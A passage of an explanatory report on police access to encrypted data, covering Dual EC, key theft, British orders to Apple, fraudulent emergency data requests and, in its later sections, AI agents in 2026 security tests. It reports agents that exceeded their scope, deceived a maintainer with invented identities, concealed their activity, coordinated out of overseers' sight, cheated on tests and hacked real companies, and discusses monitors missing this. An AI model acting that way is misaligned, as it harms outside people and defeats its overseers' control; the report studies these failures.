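In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and government agencies used to encrypt traffic between their offices. Part of the problem was Dual EC, the generator Juniper had used to produce random numbers for encryption keys. The NSA had promoted Dual EC, and NIST had adopted it as a standard. Researchers had warned in 2007 that whoever chose one of its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. Preneel lists Dual EC among the NSA's efforts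 to undermine standards.

Juniper used its own constant in Dual EC instead of the standard one, and in 2012 somebody replaced it. A team led by Stephen Checkoway found in 2016 that this small change was enough to let whoever chose the new constant decrypt recorded traffic. The altered software stayed in use for about three years. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted Dual EC at the request of the US Defense Department, and that the company's investigators had linked the later changes to Chinese hackers. It is not publicly known whether anyone held a secret for Juniper's original constant.

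The intruder in the Dual EC case changed one value in the product so that a different key would open it, and did not have to steal anyone's key. Dual EC was not a police access system, but an escrow system could be compromised in the same way. Its owner could guard the private key perfectly and still lose control if someone replaced the matching public key in the software.

In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that Chinese hackers had obtained one of its signing keys. The key was made to sign the digital passes that show a user has logged in, not to decrypt data or give police access. With it, the hackers could forge passes and read email as if they were the account holders. They got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

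The key should not have worked on most of those accounts. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer services and should have retired it in 2021, but a separate flaw made its systems accept the key for government and business email too. The State Department noticed the intrusion in its own logs and alerted Microsoft. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

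The Microsoft theft weakens Ozzie's comparison with signing keys. Microsoft had the money and staff to protect a key of this kind, but the board found that it lacked controls that other large cloud companies had. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen Apple's main update keys, so the theft does not prove that every such key will leak. Together, these cases suggest that careful companies can protect such keys for long periods, but outsiders cannot easily tell which companies are careful. The use of a stolen decryption key would also be harder to detect. The forged passes left traces in Microsoft's logs, but decrypting recorded messages on a private computer would leave none.

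### The British orders to Apple

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in trying to apply exceptional access to a major service. Its Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue a "technical capability notice", a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Green points out that such an order could make Apple change an end-to-end encrypted system so that the company held a copy of the user's key.

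The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received a notice the month before. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that removes Apple's own key to most iCloud data, including backups. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain two weeks after the report. Apple built nothing new for the police, but it can open the ordinary backups that British users were left with. Martin writes that this appears to have amounted to compliance. The feature was still available elsewhere on 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article on the community-run site anoni.net that cites Apple's support page.

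The legal case has moved slowly and much of it in secret. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued another order in September. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The judges also quote a letter from two members of the US Congress, who said that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and attorney general but prohibited it from discussing the matter further with Congress.

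On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It rejected the argument that admitting this would harm national security. It did not publish the notice's contents or decide whether the notice was lawful. The main hearing should take place in the first half of 2027.

The government says strict safeguards apply and that it "never has direct access to a company's communications systems or data". A judicial commissioner has to approve a notice, and investigators normally need separate authorisation to obtain anyone's data. These safeguards limit the British authorities, but not a hacker who reaches the key Apple has to keep. The secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to assess that risk.

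Other governments may also demand access. Green argues that if Apple gives in to Britain, it has no good reason to refuse China. The article that Schneier excerpts calls this the "least trusted country" problem. A company that opens its system to every government with a legal claim makes its users' security depend on the worst of those governments.

### Plans in the EU, Canada and Ireland

The European Commission has not yet proposed a specific way for police to read encrypted data. Preneel quotes its April 2025 security strategy, which promised an encryption roadmap in 2026. The Commission says any solution must protect cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but the strategy contained no design against which to test that promise. A separate Commission plan from June 2025 aims to give Europol, the EU's police agency, better decryption equipment from 2030. That would help with seized data without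 requiring a company to hold a new key.

Canada's government included lawful access powers in Bill C-2, a border security bill, in June 2025. After heavy criticism, it introduced a revised version as Bill C-22 in March 2026. Bill C-22 would let the government require electronic service providers to build and maintain ways to give authorities access to data. Its main technical safeguard is that providers would not have to introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into protections such as encryption. It would also require the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, to approve secret ministerial orders.

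The Canadian exemption addresses the objection in "Keys Under Doormats" more directly than the British safeguards do, because it covers what the company builds as well as who may use it. How much it protects depends on the meaning of "systemic". Most cryptographers would call a key that opens every user's messages a systemic vulnerability. A government could reply that the key is safe as long as the company guards it, and on that reading the exemption would protect very little.

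In January 2026 the Irish government approved plans for a Communications (Interception and Lawful Access) Bill to replace a 1993 law. The bill would extend interception to modern services, including encrypted messaging, and give police a legal basis for using covert surveillance software. The stated safeguards are approval by a judge, tests of necessity and proportionality, and a restriction to serious crime and threats to state security. Judicial approval would improve on the 1993 law, under which the justice minister authorises interception. If police rely on surveillance software to read end-to-end encrypted messages, Ireland may not need an escrow key, but it would need a supply of exploits.

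### AI and the weaknesses found in current cryptography

All these schemes assume that the mathematics is sound and that the danger comes from thieves, mistakes and governments. The assumption about the mathematics became less secure on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods now used online. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in software, so they have been there from the start. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods.

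The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had urged operators of national security systems to switch to such methods faster, citing discoveries by AI companies. Post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key methods, which suggests that the weaknesses are in that kind of cryptography, but neither company has named an algorithm.

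*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. It says the Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The sources also said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive research, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

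OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. There is a reasonable case for restricting the details of an attack while people replace the vulnerable systems. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and its record with Dual EC gives cryptographers a reason to distrust a rule that would let it see new weaknesses first. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

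The disclosures matter most for access systems that depend on one public key, as Clear does. If an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one, the vault would no longer protect anything. An attack that takes a huge amount of computing power may not be worthwhile against one person's messages, but it could be against a key that opens millions of phones. Escrow keys would probably be among the first targets, along with the keys that sign software updates.

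The risk grows as an access system ages. The NSA warns that cryptography built into hardware can be difficult or impossible to update, and that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. An access system built into phones would have to last as long as the phones, and any locked keys that an attacker had copied would remain exposed after the maker changed its algorithm. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. Changing them is harder when a law, a phone maker and many police forces all depend on the same access system.

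The disclosures do not show that escrow is impossible. A designer could use post-quantum cryptography from the start, and encryption without escrow has to make the same change. No public evidence shows that anyone has used the new weaknesses to obtain a police key. The weaknesses also do not give investigators a substitute for access, because the companies are withholding the methods and the move to post-quantum cryptography is meant to make those methods useless. Better mathematics would not have prevented the failures at Juniper and Microsoft, since intruders changed a constant at Juniper and stole a key from Microsoft.

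## How have criminals obtained data by posing as police?

Since at least 2021, criminals have obtained data from companies by posing as police and sending emergency data requests, which need no court order. A deceived company looks up the data and sends it, so the impostor needs no key or exploit. In the best-documented cases, the impostors wanted to find, harass or extort private individuals.

### Why companies answer without a court order

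US law generally requires a court order or other legal process before a phone or internet company gives customers' data to the government. The U.S. Code (2010) makes an exception for customer records if the company believes, in good faith, that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A parallel clause, which FindLaw reproduces, covers message contents. The law does not require companies to disclose data in these emergencies. They generally do so as a sign of good faith, according to Malwarebytes' *Hackers fool major tech companies into handing over data* (2022).

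Many of the emergencies that police cite are real. Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* (2026) lists kidnappings, bomb threats, hostage situations and searches for missing children among the reasons police contact the company. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, called the abuse of emergency requests tragic but said that police also use them in life-threatening situations every day. A missing child's phone may have moved or run out of battery by the time a judge signs an order.

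Most large technology companies have a department that reviews ordinary police requests for data. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022), these departments typically grant a request if its documents are in order and it appears to come from a real police department's email domain. An emergency request largely bypasses this review. Verizon requires an officer to certify the danger in writing, but an impostor can also sign that certification. Apple's guidelines in 2022 said only that the company "may" contact the officer's supervisor, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers Who Used Forged Legal Requests* (2022).

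The reviewer also has a strong reason not to wait. Someone could die if a genuine request is delayed, and the reviewer would probably hear about it, whereas a reviewer who grants a false request may never find out. The reviewer is also unlikely to know the sender. Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022) reports that the United States has about 18,000 police organisations. Large companies receive requests from foreign police as well.

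### The impostors of 2021 to 2023

In late March 2022, Bloomberg reported that in mid-2021 Apple and Meta had given hackers posing as police customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify internet connections. Snap, which runs Snapchat, also received a forged request, according to Axios. The requests were part of a campaign against many technology companies that began as early as January 2021, and researchers suspected that some of the senders were minors in Britain and the United States (South China Morning Post, *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*).

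A second Bloomberg report named Google and Twitter as further companies that impostors had deceived, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It also described how the criminals used the data to break into victims' accounts and to extort women and minors, in some cases for sexually explicit material. Victims who refused faced further harassment, including the publication of their personal details and false emergency calls that sent armed police to their homes.

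Both reports relied heavily on unnamed sources, and NewsNation's *Apple, Meta turned over user data to hackers pretending to be law enforcement* noted that it was unclear how much data the companies had handed over. But Google confirmed on the record that it had found a fraudulent request in 2021 from people posing as government officials. The seemingly minor details involved can connect an anonymous username to a real person and a home address, information that a stalker or blackmailer lacks.

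A later case is easier to verify because it appears in court records. 404 Media reported that Verizon gave a woman's address and phone logs to a man who had posed as a detective and was allegedly stalking her. The man threatened her and then drove, armed with a knife, to where he believed she lived. According to the article's account of the criminal complaint, quoted in Gruber (2023), the supposed search warrant was badly formatted, the police department employed no such detective, and the judge named on the warrant said the signature was not hers. The email also did not come from a government address.

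This request used a forged warrant, so the problem is not limited to emergency requests, which need no court order. A warrant protects a customer only if someone at the company checks that a judge issued it.

### The trade in police accounts

Other impostors have used real government email accounts. On 4 November 2024, the FBI warned companies that criminals were probably breaking into US and foreign government accounts and using them to send fraudulent emergency requests. Its notice, *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), said that posts about the practice on criminal forums had increased as of August that year.

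The notice's examples run from August 2023 to August 2024. One seller claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries, and another offered $100 lessons in making false requests. Both are advertisements by criminals, who have reason to exaggerate and sometimes cheat their customers, so they are better evidence of demand than of success. PayPal, the only company named in the examples, refused the request it received, which cited an investigation into child trafficking. The notice does not explain how PayPal recognised the request as false, or estimate how many false requests succeed elsewhere.

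KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that sellers also claimed to offer accounts on a commercial service that companies use to screen out fake requests. If those claims were true, criminals were already adapting to one of the main defences.

A police account may also give access to government databases. In May 2022, KrebsOnSecurity reported that hackers had obtained the login of an authorised user of a Drug Enforcement Administration information-sharing portal. The site linked the alleged break-in to a community that routinely impersonates officials to collect personal information. The agency declined to comment. An impostor with such a login would not have to persuade anyone at a company to release the data.

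### Google's portal

Many companies now ask police to use a dedicated website instead of email. Google's Law Enforcement Request System lets verified agencies submit and track legal requests. Stamos recommended such portals in 2022 because companies can more easily detect a hijacked account on a system they run themselves. He also recommended calling the agency back to confirm a request (Android Authority quotes the advice).

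In September 2025, Google confirmed that someone had created a fraudulent account in its portal for law enforcement requests. *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (Paganini, 2025) reports that a criminal group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had claimed on Telegram to have access to the portal. Google said it had disabled the account, and that nobody had used it to make a request or access data. The group also claimed to have entered an FBI background-check system, but SC Media's *Fraudulent Google law enforcement portal account deactivated* reported that the FBI had not confirmed this.

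The intruders apparently never sent a false request from the account, so the incident caused no known harm. It still matters because a portal shifts much of the checking from each request to the moment when an officer opens an account. TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal* raised concerns about Google's approval process. Reviewers have some reason to trust a request from an approved account, so wrongly approving one account could make many later requests more convincing. It is not clear whether Google's reviewers would have caught a false request from this one.

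Criminals still pose as police despite the portals. In December 2025 TechSpot, summarising a WIRED investigation, reported that an organised group had repeatedly obtained user data from technology companies by impersonating police officers. The group specialised in doxing, publishing people's private details to expose them to harassment.

### How often companies hand over data

Company transparency reports show how many emergency requests companies receive and, in some cases, how many lead them to disclose data. The figures below come from Apple, Snap's *Government Requests and Intellectual Property Takedown Notices*, Verizon, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and OpenAI. The Meta figure is calculated from the company's statement that emergency requests made up 6 percent of 81,064 US requests.

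| Company and area | Period | Emergency requests | Share that produced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, US | January–June 2026 | 35,001 | Not given |
| Meta, US | January–June 2025 | About 4,900 | Not given |
| Apple, worldwide | July–December 2025 | 3,343 | 79% |
| Snap, US | July–December 2025 | 3,081 | 67.7% |
| Snap, Canada | July–December 2025 | 1,597 | 70.6% |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 10 | 10% |

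Verizon received about 190 emergency requests a day, which made up a fifth of all the police demands it received. Apple rejected or challenged 258 of the requests it received, or about 8 percent, and provided nothing in another 433, for example because it had no relevant data. Britain and the United States sent nearly two-thirds of the requests to Apple, which provided data in 86 percent of the British cases and 75 percent of the American ones.

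Snap provided data for 86.3 percent of US search warrants and a smaller share of US emergency requests. This suggests that its staff do not approve emergency requests automatically, although some may have failed only because the data no longer existed.

None of these reports counts fraudulent requests. Apple's category for rejected requests covers those that are unclear or inappropriate, or that fail to demonstrate an emergency, without separating out impostors. A fraudulent request that succeeds would normally be counted as a genuine emergency in which the company helped.

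The trend in total requests also reveals little about how many are false. Verizon received 35,726 emergency requests in the second half of 2021 and slightly fewer in the first half of 2026. The totals in between ranged from about 32,600 to 36,700, so a few hundred false requests would be hard to notice within that variation. At a purely hypothetical rate of one false request in a thousand, impostors would be asking Verizon about roughly 35 people every six months.

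Comparing the companies' lists of requests with the police forces' own records would expose many of the fake requests, much as Ericsson's audit was supposed to expose unauthorised taps. The existing federal count is too narrow for this. Each year the attorney general reports to Congress on the accounts from which the Justice Department received emergency disclosures, so the count omits disclosures made to local police or to impostors.

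### A working system and a false name

In Athens the intruders bypassed the controls on the wiretap function, and Salt Typhoon exploited flaws that carriers could have fixed. A fake emergency request can succeed without any such failure at the company. Its staff follow the procedure as intended when they judge that someone may be in danger and send the data. Only the requester's identity is false, and no software update to the request system will correct that.

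A company can protect its own network well and still give data to someone who has broken into a small police department on another continent. Its customers' privacy therefore depends partly on the security of every agency whose requests it accepts. This resembles the "least trusted country" problem with exceptional access, but here the weak agency may be honest and just have poor passwords.

Requests that carry legal process have a milder form of this weakness. Verizon notes that federal law and the laws of many states allow police or prosecutors to issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. It received 93,805 subpoenas in the first half of 2026, far more than its emergency requests. Staff have more time to review subpoenas, but they still have to decide whether the sender is who the document says.

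Posing as police usually yields much less than controlling a wiretap system. Emergency requests mostly produce account and connection details, though Apple says it has sometimes supplied stored photos, email and backups. Impostors cannot listen to calls as they happen and must name the people they are after, and each further request gives a reviewer another chance to notice something wrong. These limits don't much hinder a stalker who wants one address.

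### What could AI change?

AI can write a fluent official letter in most languages and imitate an officer's voice on the phone, but none of the accounts of these cases describes a request that AI wrote or voiced, and the FBI's 2024 notice does not mention AI. This is only weak evidence that criminals have not tried it, because companies cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote a well-written request and cannot report fraud they never discover.

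Getting access to a government email account was arguably a bigger obstacle than writing a fluent request. Hackers deceived Apple and Meta in 2021, before chatbots that could write such requests were widely available, and some of the hackers may have been teenagers. The forum sellers in the FBI's notice advertised access to government email accounts, which suggests that these accounts were scarce. KrebsOnSecurity also described a genuine police address as one of the main things reviewers looked for.

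The Verizon case complicates this argument, because the man had neither a police account nor a convincing document. He succeeded because nobody made the checks that would have exposed him. AI would add almost nothing to an attack on a company this careless. Better writing would matter most at companies that read requests closely, since the FBI advises reviewers to look for doctored images and legal references that do not fit the supposed sender. AI could remove some of those mistakes. It could also let one person send many more requests, in more languages, although a sudden increase from one police department might attract attention.

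Imitating a voice can help criminals deceive companies that treat a phone call as proof of identity. It helps them much less if the company calls the police department at a number it already has, because the call then reaches the real police.

AI would probably make a larger difference by helping criminals break into police accounts. Small departments often run the kind of neglected software in which AI finds flaws most easily, and a criminal needs to break into only one department. An AI agent acting on its own would also need a police account, at least to deceive a careful company, even if it could manipulate people as well as some agents have in tests.

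## What have AI agents done to real computer systems?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked real companies and people during security exercises. Testers had told the agents to break into a practice target, and the agents went far outside that target to finish the exercise. People have also directed agents against real victims, and British and US authorities reported more of this in the autumn. There is no publicly known case of an agent entering, on its own initiative, a wiretap system, a store of decryption keys kept for police, or a portal that police use to request data.

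### How well agents can hack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish alone. That length has been doubling every few months, and the pace has increased, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

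Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's monitoring. In July 2026, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A hacking ability that only a leading company's models have today may therefore be widely available within a year.

The 2026 incidents involved very different levels of skill. Anthropic's agents mostly got in through weak passwords and similar lapses, while OpenAI's combined several zero-days.

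### The UK test of July 2026

AISI told agents to retrieve a protected piece of data, known as a flag, from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests. It did not tell the agents to keep away from real people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

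Agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent rather than separate attacks.

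That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

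The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July. They caught it through general network monitoring because there was no live monitoring of the agents.

UK AISI concluded that the agents did all this to solve the exercise. Some faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, which probably encouraged the agents to look outside them. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. None of them tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

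### Would better information have stopped Mythos 5?

Mythos 5's written reasoning described the maintainers as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If the model had attacked only because it misunderstood its situation, correcting the misunderstanding should have stopped the attack. UK AISI tested this and published the results on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and a longer paper.

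In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. Agents on long tasks work from a running summary of what they have done. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 steps, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

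After about four of the 16 added statements of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every run the researchers observed with all 16 statements. The attack rate fell, to three runs in 25, only when they added a section telling the model not to attack.

Mythos 5 therefore responded much more to a prohibition than to evidence of harm. Three in 25 is a high failure rate for a direct order, but operators would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

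Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, and all the clearly invalid ones they found favoured carrying on. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though this is more speculative because they had little information about the training.

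They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
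| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero offers limited reassurance, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might have overcome the obstacles. The low rates for the newest Claude models are also hard to interpret, since those models often suspected that the exercise was testing their conduct and may behave worse when they do not suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It might be more careful with a target it believed was real, so its rate may be too high.

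### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident, also in July, was larger. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a flag. There were 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and to prevent agents on different exercises from communicating.

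According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these exercises found a way to use an internal server to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then looked for answers on outside services and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. About 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages were among the 198 unsolved ones.

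The agents began by trying to cheat on a test, which is common. UK AISI found cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations. The Hugging Face attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the correct flag, and although some had read online that the grader would also check how they had obtained it, OpenAI's version did not.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) judged at the end of July that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had stayed focused on their assigned tests and had not pursued independent goals. But OpenAI's fuller account, published four weeks later, described some agents that stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began collecting access, credentials and information that might help the group, which they called a "swarm". One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". From 13 to 19 July, agents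 also broke into OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

This is the clearest public example of agents seeking something beyond their assigned task. Collecting credentials because they may be useful later is a different kind of behaviour from looking up the answer to a question, and it would be dangerous in almost any network. But it does not amount to a plan against the agents' overseers, and OpenAI's account describes no agent trying to prevent its own shutdown.

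Some agents read the messages and declined to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after a fellow agent posted a "GO" message, which it treated as authorisation.

One OpenAI team noticed an agent using the messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the messages meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in it. OpenAI already used monitoring on much of its other work but had not been running it on these tests. It later found that this monitoring, in its current form, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

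OpenAI also found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary customers' agents behave, but a better one to the risk inside AI companies, which run their newest models with the fewest restrictions.

### Anthropic's disclosures

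OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and on 9 September it added a fourth that the first search had missed. In all four, a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. They did not specify which computers were off limits.

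In four runs of an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the exercise's fictional one, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In each run it recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. When Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually continued, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

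Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published malicious software on a public registry, from which 15 real systems installed it, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it needed a phone number to open an email account, and it tried to get money for one by trying credentials for online payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency. These attempts failed, and it found a free email service. Members of Congress complained in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office that Anthropic had not fully explained how the model sought the money or how close it came to getting any.

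The agent looked for money as a means of finishing the exercise. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. The intrusion at the security company was the same regardless of the agent's ultimate aim.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude had described the targets as simulated in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up.

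Anthropic's test results for Mythos 5 partly differ from AISI's. In Anthropic's reconstruction, stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, but the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI saw no such effect even with all 16 statements. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs in one of its simulations, compared with 1 percent or less in AISI's. The scenarios differed, so neither figure measures how often these models misbehave in general.

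Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A model can evidently weaken oversight without trying to evade it. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a second set of cases, from evaluations and everyday work at the company. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic rated these cases as much less severe and their impact as minimal.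 Most look like shortcuts around an obstacle in the assigned work.

Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google, which suggest that the problem extends beyond two developers. The citation does not establish what task either agent had been given or whether it had a goal beyond that task.

At least one reported case happened outside testing. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions media reports about an Australian who asked an agent to book an early gym class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, which nobody had asked it to do, and removed another customer to make room. The account is second-hand, and the offence was small.

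### Attacks that people carried out with agents

In September, Anthropic (2026) described attacks that people carried out with Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It argued that AI speeds up every stage of an attack and lets people with few resources go after more targets. It considered this a greater danger than AI developing exploits, which it said gets too much attention in public discussion.

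The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a similar pattern on 24 November, with "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

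On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). These campaigns show that agents now work against defended systems outside the laboratory, but not that agents choose their own victims, because people chose the victims here. Such campaigns appear to be far more common than incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

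### METR's view of Anthropic's risk

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

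The judgement was about catastrophic harm, a much higher bar than breaking into a company, so the incidents do not contradict it. But a risk that is low because models have limited capability may not stay low for long, since models can complete increasingly long hacking tasks.

### No known case involving lawful access

None of the accounts from AISI, OpenAI or Anthropic describes an agent entering a wiretap system, an access-key store or a police portal, and no known press report does either. In the closest known incident, which was much milder, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. Police systems marked the tip as spam. Anyone can use a tip form, and it gives the sender no access to other people's data.

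The lack of a known case is stronger evidence where someone has searched for one. In September, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from its testing, training and research. Software picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. An agent that had entered a carrier's wiretap system would very likely have stood out, so this is fairly good evidence that none did so in the transcripts Anthropic searched.

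The evidence is much weaker elsewhere, because nobody can search the transcripts of every customer's agent or of open models that people run on their own computers. Victims may not notice intrusions either. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected theirs until Anthropic told them. The owner of a wiretap system also has extra reasons to keep a breach secret.

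The tests also gave agents little reason to target wiretap systems. The agents were looking for flags, test answers, credentials and email accounts, and a wiretap would have helped with hardly any of these. Even if each of Mythos 5's 43 runs in the UK test had offered a real opportunity and motive to attack a wiretap system, finding no attacks would not rule out a substantial tendency to do so. An agent that attacked in 7 percent of such runs would still have about a 4 percent chance of completing all 43 without an attack.

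## Are lawful access mechanisms especially valuable to an AI agent?

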